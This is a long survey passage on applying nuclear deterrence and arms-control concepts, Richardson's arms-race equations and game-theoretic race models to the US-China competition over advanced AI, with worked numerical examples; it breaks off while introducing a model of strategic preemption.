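# Nuclear Deterrence and Arms-Control Concepts Applied to the AI Race

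## Background: nuclear strategy and the AI race

Nuclear strategy is the body of thought that developed after 1945 about weapons able to destroy a whole society in a day. Its two main parts are deterrence and arms control. Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act, by threatening punishment or by making success unlikely. Arms control is cooperation between rivals to make their weapons less dangerous to both. Since about 2015, researchers have applied ideas from both parts to the competition over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), above all between the United States and China. Company heads, UN officials and American policymakers have done the same since 2023. Some borrow only the vocabulary, while others propose entire policies on the nuclear model, such as an international inspectorate for AI or a standing threat to sabotage any state that tries to use AI to dominate others.

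### Deterrence and the second strike

A state can deter an attack by making it likely to fail, for example by fortifying its border, so that the attacker sees little to gain (deterrence by denial). It can also threaten to retaliate so severely that no gain would be worth it, for example by destroying the attacker's cities (deterrence by punishment). Deterrence by punishment doesn't require a defence, only weapons that would survive the attack and a rival who believes the state would use them.

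Nuclear weapons pushed strategists towards deterrence by punishment. Bernard Brodie, until then a theorist of naval war at Yale, observed at the start of his founding essay, *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), that air defence could keep pace with bombers before 1945. Ankit Panda, a nuclear-policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, illustrates the change in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026): in March 1945 it took more than 300 American B-29 bombers to burn Tokyo and kill over 100,000 people, and in August one B-29 destroyed Hiroshima with one bomb. A defence that shot down nine bombers in ten would have been a triumph against raids like the one on Tokyo, but it would still lose cities if each bomber carried a nuclear weapon.

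Brodie wrote that the military had so far existed to win wars, but "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." He argued that a state would have every encouragement to use the bomb if it did not fear retaliation in kind, so the first step in any American security programme was to guarantee the ability to retaliate. Strategists later called this a second-strike capability, meaning the ability to retaliate devastatingly after absorbing an enemy's first attack. A first strike is the opening attack, and planners call it counterforce when it targets the enemy's nuclear weapons in the hope of preventing retaliation.

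Under mutual assured destruction, starting a nuclear war is suicidal because each side could still retaliate after a counterforce attack on its nuclear forces. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) dates this restraint to the late 1950s. Military planners never stopped considering counterforce attacks, however, and Pimpale worries that a large lead in AI could make them feasible again.

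The idea of fighting and winning a nuclear war persisted after 1946, and nuclear-armed states still want their forces to do much more than deter. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, wants "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Anyone who applies "the lesson of the nuclear age" to AI therefore has to choose between lessons that nuclear specialists dispute.

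### Arms control as cooperation between enemies

Two states that deter each other still share an interest in avoiding war by mistake and unlimited spending. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin started from such shared interests in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), where they defined arms control as every form of military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits its scope and violence if it comes, or lowers the political and economic cost of preparing for it.

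Under this definition, the parties don't have to be friendly or reduce their weapons. A hotline qualifies, and so could an understanding that leaves each side's retaliatory forces alone, because both are safer when neither fears being disarmed. Arms control in this sense supplements deterrence. A ban is only one form of arms control, and historically a rare one, though it is often what people picture when they want to apply arms control to AI.

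Proposals to apply arms control to AI borrow from a practice that is itself weakening. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts who may have nuclear weapons, ended without an agreed document. Analysts at Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, doubt that anyone can rebuild the treaty system of the superpower era now that there are three nuclear "peers", but they think smaller agreements on the use of AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than other kinds.

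### The AI race

The direct competitors are companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Their governments fund, buy from and regulate them, and treat the outcome of the race as a matter of national power. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give the usual reason in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, arguing that AI could greatly amplify whatever power a state already has.

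The companies compete to train better models. A training run is the computation that produces a model, often using many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The developer starts with a network of numbers, called weights, and has it predict the next piece of an enormous body of text. It then measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process many times. After that, the developer trains the model further by rewarding it for completing tasks. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it and run the model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to make.

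Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI, counted in operations or in chips. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so a country's stock of chips is a rough guide to whether it can compete. Chips are also physical objects from a small number of suppliers, so governments can count or withhold them more easily than algorithms. Developers are now building compute on an industrial scale. According to *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, xAI's data centres around Memphis will draw gigawatts of power to run training clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

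The AI race might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at a human level, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Some strategists expect whoever wins the AI race to gain a decisive and lasting advantage. They argue that a company whose AI systems can do AI research could use thousands of copies to design the next generation, which would be better still at the research. A lead of a few months, which would normally close, would widen instead. Daryl Kimball reports in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research. Iskander Rehman, in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* (2025), describes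 the feared military result as a "wonder weapon" that could override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems.

Rehman is unsure, and contrasts this with the work of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread. Electricity and the internet took years or decades to change economies, and the states that gained most were often those that absorbed a technology well, regardless of who invented it. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a separate dispute over imitation, in which one camp expects rivals to copy breakthroughs quickly and the other expects catching up to become slower and costlier.

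How well nuclear concepts apply to the AI race depends largely on whether a small lead can turn into permanent dominance. If it can, a state that is falling behind has reason to consider desperate measures, and ideas about surprise attack and deterrence apply fully. If leads stay small or AI's effects arrive slowly, the contest looks much more like ordinary industrial rivalry, with some dangerous military applications.

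### How the nuclear comparison spread

Katja Grace wrote one of the earliest studies in 2015, on the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb. Other researchers later wrote about military AI. By 2019, Bill Gates was comparing AI to nuclear technology, calling both promising and dangerous, a remark that Horowitz and Kahn recall in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

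The comparison between AI and nuclear technology reached a wide public in 2023. Leading machine-learning scientists signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the American regulator of nuclear power plants (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). These were safety proposals, modeled more on the institutions that manage civilian nuclear technology than on deterrence.

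From 2024, Washington's favourite comparison for the AI race was the Manhattan Project. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Project", section IV of *Situational Awareness*, that the leading laboratories would merge under government direction, partly because he thought private companies could not keep superintelligence from China. A congressional commission on China also recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme in 2024, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

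The Manhattan Project is a weak historical comparison for the AI race. The US government owned and directed the project, kept it secret and had a single goal for it. Lawfare, a national-security publication, puts its cost at about 0.4 per cent of national output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. Experts at a roundtable that the Federation of American Scientists held in February 2026 instead put the whole project's cost at less than $50 billion in current money, against more than $400 billion going into AI data centres. By either measure AI is the larger undertaking, and most of the money is private. Several participants said the comparison hides the most important fact about AI today, that the government is not its main builder and cannot manage it through secrecy or direct control. An op-ed in the South China Morning Post argues more harshly that the American state has gone from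 owner to tenant under the Genesis Mission, a federal plan to combine Energy Department resources with those of technology companies.

The strategy papers of 2025 and 2026 took their ideas from the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Predd, Baker and colleagues at the RAND Corporation argued in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026) that people will enjoy the benefits of AI only if a global security architecture keeps competing powers reasonably stable. Dodge and Hochberg oppose any arms control for AI.

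### What an analogy can do

The fullest survey of this literature comes from Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language works that use the nuclear case explicitly to draw lessons for governing AI. Reference lists supplied a few more, and 43 works met the criteria. She sorted them by the problem their authors were trying to solve:

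- **Early development of a transformative technology.** Toby Ord, for instance, studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and concluded that nobody should put off AI safety work in the belief that secrecy will preserve a lead.
- **International security and strategy.** MAIM belongs here. Most scholars in this group decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, though they accept that its military uses could produce one.
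- **International institutions and agreements.** Many authors discuss an IAEA for AI, and most of them stress how badly the model fits software that changes quickly and is hard to monitor.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** Authors look to nuclear power plants for rules on licensing, liability and incident reporting. This is the most optimistic group.

Critics usually object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for the comparison to be useful. Hatz replies that much of its use doesn't depend on similarity, and that only copying a policy outright requires a close match. Nuclear theory gives analysts a precise language for strategic problems, including the ways in which AI's problems differ. Nuclear history provides warnings, and analysts can learn even from a policy that would fail for AI because the technologies differ. Radical schemes of the 1940s, such as the American Baruch Plan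 for international control of atomic energy, make bold proposals for AI easier to discuss.

This is persuasive, but the sample limits how far it applies. Hatz excluded works that did not engage enough with an actual nuclear case, so the 43 works show what careful users can learn from the analogy, but they don't show what happens when a cabinet secretary uses it in a speech.

The second case worries Rebecca Gibbons. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), she writes that the nuclear comparison has won out over some fifty others, is now everywhere in government rhetoric, and is misdirecting policy. She tests it on command and control, among other things. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide, more or less alone, to release a model that may eventually harm millions. Gibbons finds this parallel useful as a warning about giving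 too few people too much power, but thinks it breaks down over how the harm happens. A launch kills directly and within the hour, whereas a released model does damage later, through people who choose to misuse it. She quotes a recent *Foreign Affairs* essay that finds no nuclear counterpart to "the public release of a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability."

In his Federation of American Scientists essay, Panda objects that nobody can say how much compute a dangerous AI system requires, because data, training methods and design matter too. Nuclear inspectors know what quantity of enriched uranium or plutonium to look for because physics fixes roughly how much a bomb needs. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), he and Christopher David LaRoche argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than any international framework.

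Hatz and Gibbons disagree less than their titles suggest. Hatz defends the use of nuclear ideas as tools, while Gibbons criticizes the habit of importing their assumptions unexamined. A fair test of any concept can guard against that habit by listing the conditions that made it work with nuclear weapons and checking whether each holds for AI. Deterrence by punishment, for example, needed retaliatory forces that could survive an attack and a victim able to identify the attacker. If a condition fails for AI, the next question is whether governments could create it. The secure second strike also had to be created, and in 1946 Brodie wanted the United States to build it.

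## Mathematical models of nuclear arms races

Calling the competition over AI an arms race implies that each side builds because the other does. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who also pioneered the mathematics of weather, put this idea into equations while serving in a Quaker ambulance unit in the First World War. He published a first version in 1919, but his work on war became widely known only after his death in 1953. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) says the equations have shaped thinking about arms races much as supply and demand curves have shaped thinking about markets.

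### Richardson's equations

Let x and y be the arms levels of two countries, measured for example by annual military spending. Richardson's model gives the rate at which each level changes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term ky is the first country's reaction to the second country's arms, and a larger k means a stronger reaction. Richardson called the term −ax fatigue. Forces cost money and use up political patience, so the more a country has, the harder it is to add more. The constant g is grievance, the build-up a country would pursue even against an unarmed neighbour, and a negative g represents goodwill. The constants l, b and h have the same meanings for the second country.

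Arms levels stop changing when both rates are zero, which happens at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show that arms levels return to this equilibrium after a disturbance if ab is greater than kl. If ab is smaller than kl, they move away from it.

Suppose that a = b = 0.5, k = l = 0.3 and g = h = 2. Then ab is 0.25, kl is 0.09, and both sides settle at 10. At that level, reaction adds 3 a year to each side's arms, grievance adds 2, and fatigue removes 5. With no rival to react to, each side would settle at 4. If k and l instead rise to 0.6, kl becomes 0.36. Starting from 10, each side then reaches about 62 after ten years and 202 after twenty, and continues to grow without limit.

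Because stability depends on the product kl, a weak reaction by one country can offset a strong reaction by the other. If only the first country raises its reaction to 0.6, the race still settles, at about 31 for the first country and 23 for the second. Smith notes that each pair among three countries can be stable while the three together are not. This happens with the first set of numbers above, where three countries that each react at 0.3 to both of the others escalate without limit, exactly as two countries do at 0.6.

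Grievance does not appear in the stability condition, so two countries with goodwill toward each other can still race if they react strongly to each other's arms and start with enough of them. Richardson thought that "much of what is blamed as aggressive intentions" was defensiveness. He also tried a version in which each country reacts only to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. That version is always stable, and he rejected it as inadequate because arms races do occur.

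*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) extends the model to governments that respond late and finds a critical delay beyond which the equilibrium becomes unstable. One possible result is a chronic arms race that continues indefinitely without escalating out of control.

### Testing the model against history

Richardson tested his model on the years before 1914, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He assumed that the two blocs had the same reaction rate k and the same fatigue rate a, which let him add the equations together. Yearly growth in combined spending should then rise linearly with combined spending, with a slope of k − a.

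The four countries spent £199.2 million in 1909 and £289.0 million in 1913. Plotted against total spending, the yearly increases of 5.6, 10.1, 23.8 and 50.3 million lie very close to a straight line with a slope of 0.73 a year. The positive slope means that reaction outweighed fatigue. The line reaches zero growth at about £195 million, which Richardson took to be the amount of armament that goodwill between the blocs, measured by trade, could have offset. Spending in 1909 was barely above that amount, and he believed that a slightly smaller build-up might have avoided the war. He was struck by how regular the figures were and wrote, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016), that foreign politics then had "a rather machine-like quality", somewhere between the predictability of the moon and the freedom of a young bachelor.

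The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because it has only four points and adding the equations together discards the information about who was reacting to whom. The graph could have looked the same if each bloc's arms industry had lobbied for a bigger budget every year, regardless of what the other bloc did. Smith calls this an identification problem because exponential growth may come from action and reaction, from pressures inside each country, or from a common response to a third country.

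Later researchers estimated the two equations separately to see whether one country's arms predicted the other's. Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, reviewed these studies and found limited evidence for a stable Richardson-type relationship. The relationship seemed to hold better for India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997, but it appears to have broken down at about the time both tested nuclear weapons. Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017), in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, applied the model to the Ethiopia–Eritrea war (1998–2000), using x and y to represent hostility instead of arms. One of the model's important predictions failed, and they concluded that it was of limited use for describing escalation.

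The American and Soviet case also gives the model little support. RAND's *Defense budget interactions revisited* (1977) re-estimated a model of American, Soviet and Chinese defence budgets after the CIA revised its figures for Soviet spending. Neither of two statistical methods gave estimates useful for choosing a strategy, and RAND suggested modelling particular areas of the competition instead. The two sides may well have responded to each other in particular weapons, such as submarine-launched missiles, in ways that total budgets don't show.

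Some American hawks go further and deny that the Soviet Union was reacting to the United States. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The “Action Reaction” Arms Race Narrative* (2021) calls the idea of an American-led cycle a myth that survives because few commentators look at the history. David Trachtenberg, writing for the same institute, points to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The United States capped its land-based long-range missiles and gave up strategic defences, yet the Soviet stockpile grew faster. This is evidence against the view that restraint automatically produces restraint. It is weaker evidence against action and reaction in general, because the United States was fitting several warheads to each missile in the same years.

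### Equations without decisions

The main objection to Richardson's model is that it leaves out decision-making. Its equations include no goals, budgets or choice between arming and negotiating. Richardson knew this, and said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think."

Richardson's equations do not include the outbreak of war. The critic Piaggio asked why spending that rises to infinity should mean war rather than bankruptcy, which seemed more natural. Richardson replied that no state had ever gone bankrupt from an arms race, and that the strain of one could make the outbreak of war feel like a relief. Diehl (2020), in *What Richardson Got Right (and Wrong) About Arms Races and War*, finds the idea of relief unconvincing because it does not specify how much strain is enough. Richardson's own count was also a problem for his argument, since historians mentioned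 an arms race for only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. Researchers now broadly agree that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but still dispute whether they cause wars or are a symptom of the hostility that does.

Governments that plan ahead do not necessarily make an arms race more stable. In *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, Brito and Intriligator (1974) model countries that divide their income between consumption and weapons according to their own preferences. An equilibrium exists if each extra weapon adds less security than the last. It is stable when governments consider only present arms levels, but may not be when they use current trends to forecast each other's arsenals and plan accordingly.

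### The missile war model

Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito, both economists, also supplied the missing war. In Intriligator's model each country has a stock of missiles, M, and a count of casualties, N. For country 1, with the letters changed here to avoid confusion with Richardson's:

dM₁/dt = −r₁M₁ − f₂c₂r₂M₂

dN₁/dt = v₂(1 − c₂)r₂M₂

Country 1 fires its missiles at the rate r₁, which reduces its stock. Country 2 has M₂ missiles and fires r₂M₂ of them per unit of time. It aims a share c₂ of these at country 1's missiles, and each destroys f₂ missiles on average. It aims the rest at cities, and each causes v₂ casualties. In the model, the best plan is to fire at the enemy's missiles first and at cities later.

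A government considering war would estimate the damage the other side could still inflict in return. *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* explains how Intriligator and Brito used this estimate to define two thresholds of expected damage. Above the higher one, a government will not start a war, and below the lower one, it still regards war as an option. Between them is a grey zone, where a government has no inclination to attack but the other side does not reliably deter it.

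In a simplified example, an attacker fires all its missiles at the enemy's missiles, each one destroys half a missile on average, and the victim fires back whatever survives. A government is deterred if it expects 100 or more missiles in reply, but may still choose war if it expects fewer than 40.

| Missiles of A and B | Left to A if B strikes first | Left to B if A strikes first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
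| 60 and 60 | 30 | 30 | War is an option for both |
| 150 and 150 | 75 | 75 | Grey zone for both |
| 300 and 300 | 150 | 150 | Mutual deterrence |
| 300 and 600 | 0 | 450 | War is an option for B |
| 150 and 300 | 0 | 225 | War is an option for B |

With equal arsenals, mutual deterrence begins at 200 missiles each. On a graph of one arsenal against the other, the region of mutual deterrence is a wedge that starts at that point and widens as the arsenals grow. An arms race from 60 each to 300 each ends inside the wedge, so it makes war less likely. Disarming from 300 each to 60 each leaves the wedge, as does a one-sided cut from 300 to 150. Even a cut from 1,000 each to 300 each, which begins and ends inside the wedge, is dangerous if one side makes its whole reduction before the other starts. *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (Intriligator and Brito, 1984) concludes more generally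 that either an arms race or a disarming race can lead to peace or to war, depending on where it starts and ends.

Improving missiles, unlike adding more of them, raises the number each side needs for mutual deterrence. If each missile destroyed an average of 0.8 enemy missiles instead of 0.5, a side with 300 missiles would have only 60 left after an attack by an equal arsenal, and mutual deterrence would require 500 on each side. If one warhead could destroy more than one enemy warhead, as it might when several sit in the same silo, equal arsenals of any size would not be enough for mutual deterrence. Intriligator and Brito therefore warned that a race to improve weapons can make crises more dangerous.

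Critics of the model accept its logic but dispute its assumptions. *Arms Races and War Initiation* (1986) presents two sets of alternative models, with different assumptions about what would provoke or deter an attack and what a nuclear war would be like. Most of them suggest that arms races are unlikely to produce a stable peace. Near-complete disarmament remains hazardous if safety depends on the ability to retaliate, but mutual cuts to moderate levels do not raise the risk of war and may lower it. The example above also depends on its assumptions. If ten surviving missiles were enough to deter an attack, mutual deterrence would begin at 20 missiles each, and nearly all the disarmament that looked dangerous would be safe.

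The two families of models describe different kinds of stability. Arms-race stability, which Richardson's condition describes, means that neither side has a strong reason to build more or faster because the other does. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first, even when it expects war. Two countries could hold steady at 60 missiles each for decades and have arms-race stability without crisis stability. They could also race from 1,000 to 2,000 missiles each at ruinous expense while neither dared to attack. A policy that improves one kind of stability may damage the other, so anyone who wants to "stabilise" the AI race has to specify which kind they mean.

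### What an AI race lacks

The models assume that each side can count the other's arms. Military budgets were an imperfect measure, since countries differ in how much capability they get for their money, but missiles in silos were a fairly good one. AI has no equivalent, because a count of chips does not capture better training methods or stolen model weights. A government cannot react steadily to its rival's level of arms if it does not know that level, and an exaggerated estimate would drive the race as well as a true one.

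In Richardson's model, countries also react to each other's arms levels indefinitely, and being ahead on a particular date gives them no lasting advantage. If the winner of the AI race could gain one, that race calls for models that include a prize. Smith reports a related argument that Brito and Intriligator made in 1999. They thought Richardson's approach would stop being useful for military technologies with increasing returns, where each addition is worth more than the last, because the leader's dominance would grow and the others would turn to other means, such as terrorism.

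Finally, these models treat arms only as an expense. Fatigue restrains Richardson's race because warships earn nothing, whereas AI earns revenue that can fund further building. In the equations, this would make a and b negative, and spending would grow even if k and l were zero, with neither side reacting to the other. The condition that ab exceeds kl would no longer guarantee stability, because it assumes that a and b are positive. The identification problem would also be worse, because most investors in AI are seeking a profit. Even a perfect exponential curve of American and Chinese spending would not show that either country was reacting to the other.

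## Mathematical models of the AI race

In Richardson's model, countries react to each other indefinitely without making choices. Models of the AI race usually come from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. These race models have a finish line and a prize, and most include a disaster that would hurt every player. Solving one means finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The equilibrium is often bad for every player.

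### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

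A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, then in the symmetric equilibrium all the teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Its own win is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so the higher chance of winning adds es × ε/μ to its expected payoff. But its AI is also less likely to work if it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(en), with a maximum of 1.

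With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, the race ends in disaster half the time, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time and its expected payoff would be 0.5. But neither could rely on the other to stay completely safe, because a team that gave up 0.01 of safety would gain 0.01 from its better chance of winning and lose only 0.005 from the added risk. If enmity is 0.5 instead of 1, this incentive disappears and both teams choose complete safety.

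More teams make the race more dangerous. With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Reducing safety improves a team's chance of winning by as much as before, but the team bears the consequences only if it wins, which now happens one time in five.

More information also usually raises the chance of disaster. The table gives that chance when e = 1 and μ = 2, so capability matters more than it did above.

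| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

"Racing to the Precipice" (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can develop AI faster by taking fewer safety precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risk, because being cautious would let a stronger team win. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second-placed team and e is how much teams dislike a rival winning. At any higher safety level, the second-placed team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake. The leader therefore takes more risk when its lead is small. Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, take less risk because they can't tell when it would help them win.

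The pattern has exceptions. Between two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with public knowledge and 78 per cent with private knowledge. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if μ is high and each team knows only its own capability, since only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. Armstrong and colleagues thought complete ignorance was realistic because AI researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. That was a fair description in 2013 but is much less accurate now.

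### When safety research backfires

Unlike Armstrong's teams, which choose once, the two states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) repeatedly decide whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up. It can deploy the strongest version its knowledge allows, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Stronger versions are more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 the technology is safe and always works. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 in a disaster. Since e is below 1, each state would rather lose the race than have a disaster.

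In one numerical example, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. If the strongest version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both states hold off. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard still waits. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy the strongest version they have.

If safety researchers reduce the risk of the strongest version from 18 per cent to 16, each use becomes slightly safer, but both states start using versions that they would otherwise have held back. With the other numbers in the example, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 9 per cent to about 17. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Once the technology is so safe that both states would deploy it anyway, further improvements reduce the danger. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner,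 so safety research is more likely to backfire between moderate rivals. Where the model has several equilibria, these results describe the least dangerous one, and real states might do worse.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A laggard that dreads losing, and has good enough technology to have a real chance of winning, will deploy the most capable version it knows how to build. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A laggard with little to fear from losing, or little chance of winning, waits instead, and the race then becomes more dangerous when it catches up. An outside power might therefore reduce the risk by helping a desperate laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues are wary of such interventions and think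 reducing enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never raises the risk.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong's highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the model for two states but make winning a matter of probability. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

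1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning when m is 2 and a 99 per cent chance when m is 10. In a less decisive race, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so both states are careful. Risk therefore generally rises with m.

Decisiveness also determines whether it is dangerous for states to see each other's capability. They may learn that they are far apart, which gives the laggard little reason to race, or that they are close, in which case a little less safety could decide the result. In the main example, with enmity at 0.9, states that know each other's capability take less risk than states that know only their own when decisiveness, m, is below about 6, and more risk when it is above that. Armstrong's warning about public information between bitter rivals therefore applies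 only to very decisive races. In both models, ignorance of one's own capability never makes the race more dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are risky too, both states take less care, because each depends partly on the other's precautions and benefits less from its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical races. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles while the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly revealing its capabilities. When the launch of Sputnik showed everyone that the space race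 was close, the United States sped up and put its own satellite in orbit four months later.

These cases don't test the model. The missile build-up was dangerous because of the number of weapons, which the model leaves out, not because of skipped precautions. South Africa's secret bomb programme, the paper's example of a small and hidden gap, had produced six weapons by 1990, when the superpowers had tens of thousands.

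The Manhattan Project is better evidence, at least about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a weapon, and it put speed first. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but later calculations made this look very unlikely, and the United States went ahead with the first test in 1945. If AI follows the same course, the race will become more dangerous as the route to AGI becomes clearer.

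### Racing as a prisoner's dilemma

All these models assume that the players race, and examine how carefully they do it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines whether two countries would race at all. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at RAND, which also published the 2025 paper.

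Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a normal pace of AI development and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI, receiving a payoff of A while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x < 0.5. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents catastrophes such as losing control of the AI or its misuse to make weapons.

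Let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. A country that accelerates alone can expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, less the cost c. The table gives country 1's expected payoff, then country 2's.

| | Country 2: normal pace | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: normal pace** | 6, 6 | 4.4 − c, 7.6 − c |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 7.6 − c, 4.4 − c | 6 − c, 6 − c |

If country 2 keeps to its normal pace, country 1 gains 1.6 − c by accelerating, so it benefits if c is below 1.6. In general, it benefits if c is below (0.5 − x)(A − B). With c = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both then get 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both kept to their normal pace.

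With c = 3, a country that accelerates alone gets 4.6 instead of 6, so neither country has a reason to accelerate if both are keeping a normal pace. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium, because a country that slows down alone gets 1.4 instead of 3. A high risk therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Each government must also believe that the other sees the risk and will hold back, so Abraham and colleagues stress shared information and ways to check compliance.

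Game theorists call a game with this pair of equilibria a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay, argues that building nuclear weapons was a prisoner's dilemma, but using them under mutual assured destruction was a stag hunt, because neither side wanted to launch if the other didn't. In RAND's model, a low c makes the AI race resemble the decision to build nuclear weapons, and a high c makes it resemble the decision to launch them.

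Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. Profits from ordinary AI then matter too. Cooperation is easier to sustain if slower development is profitable in the meantime and AGI seems far off.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

David Tan, a finance scholar, reaches a bleaker result. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that could each deploy an AGI worth V. Deployment costs the leader I. The AGI is safe with probability p, and if it isn't, a disaster costs each state D. If it is safe, the follower gets a share S of its value. The expected payoffs are:

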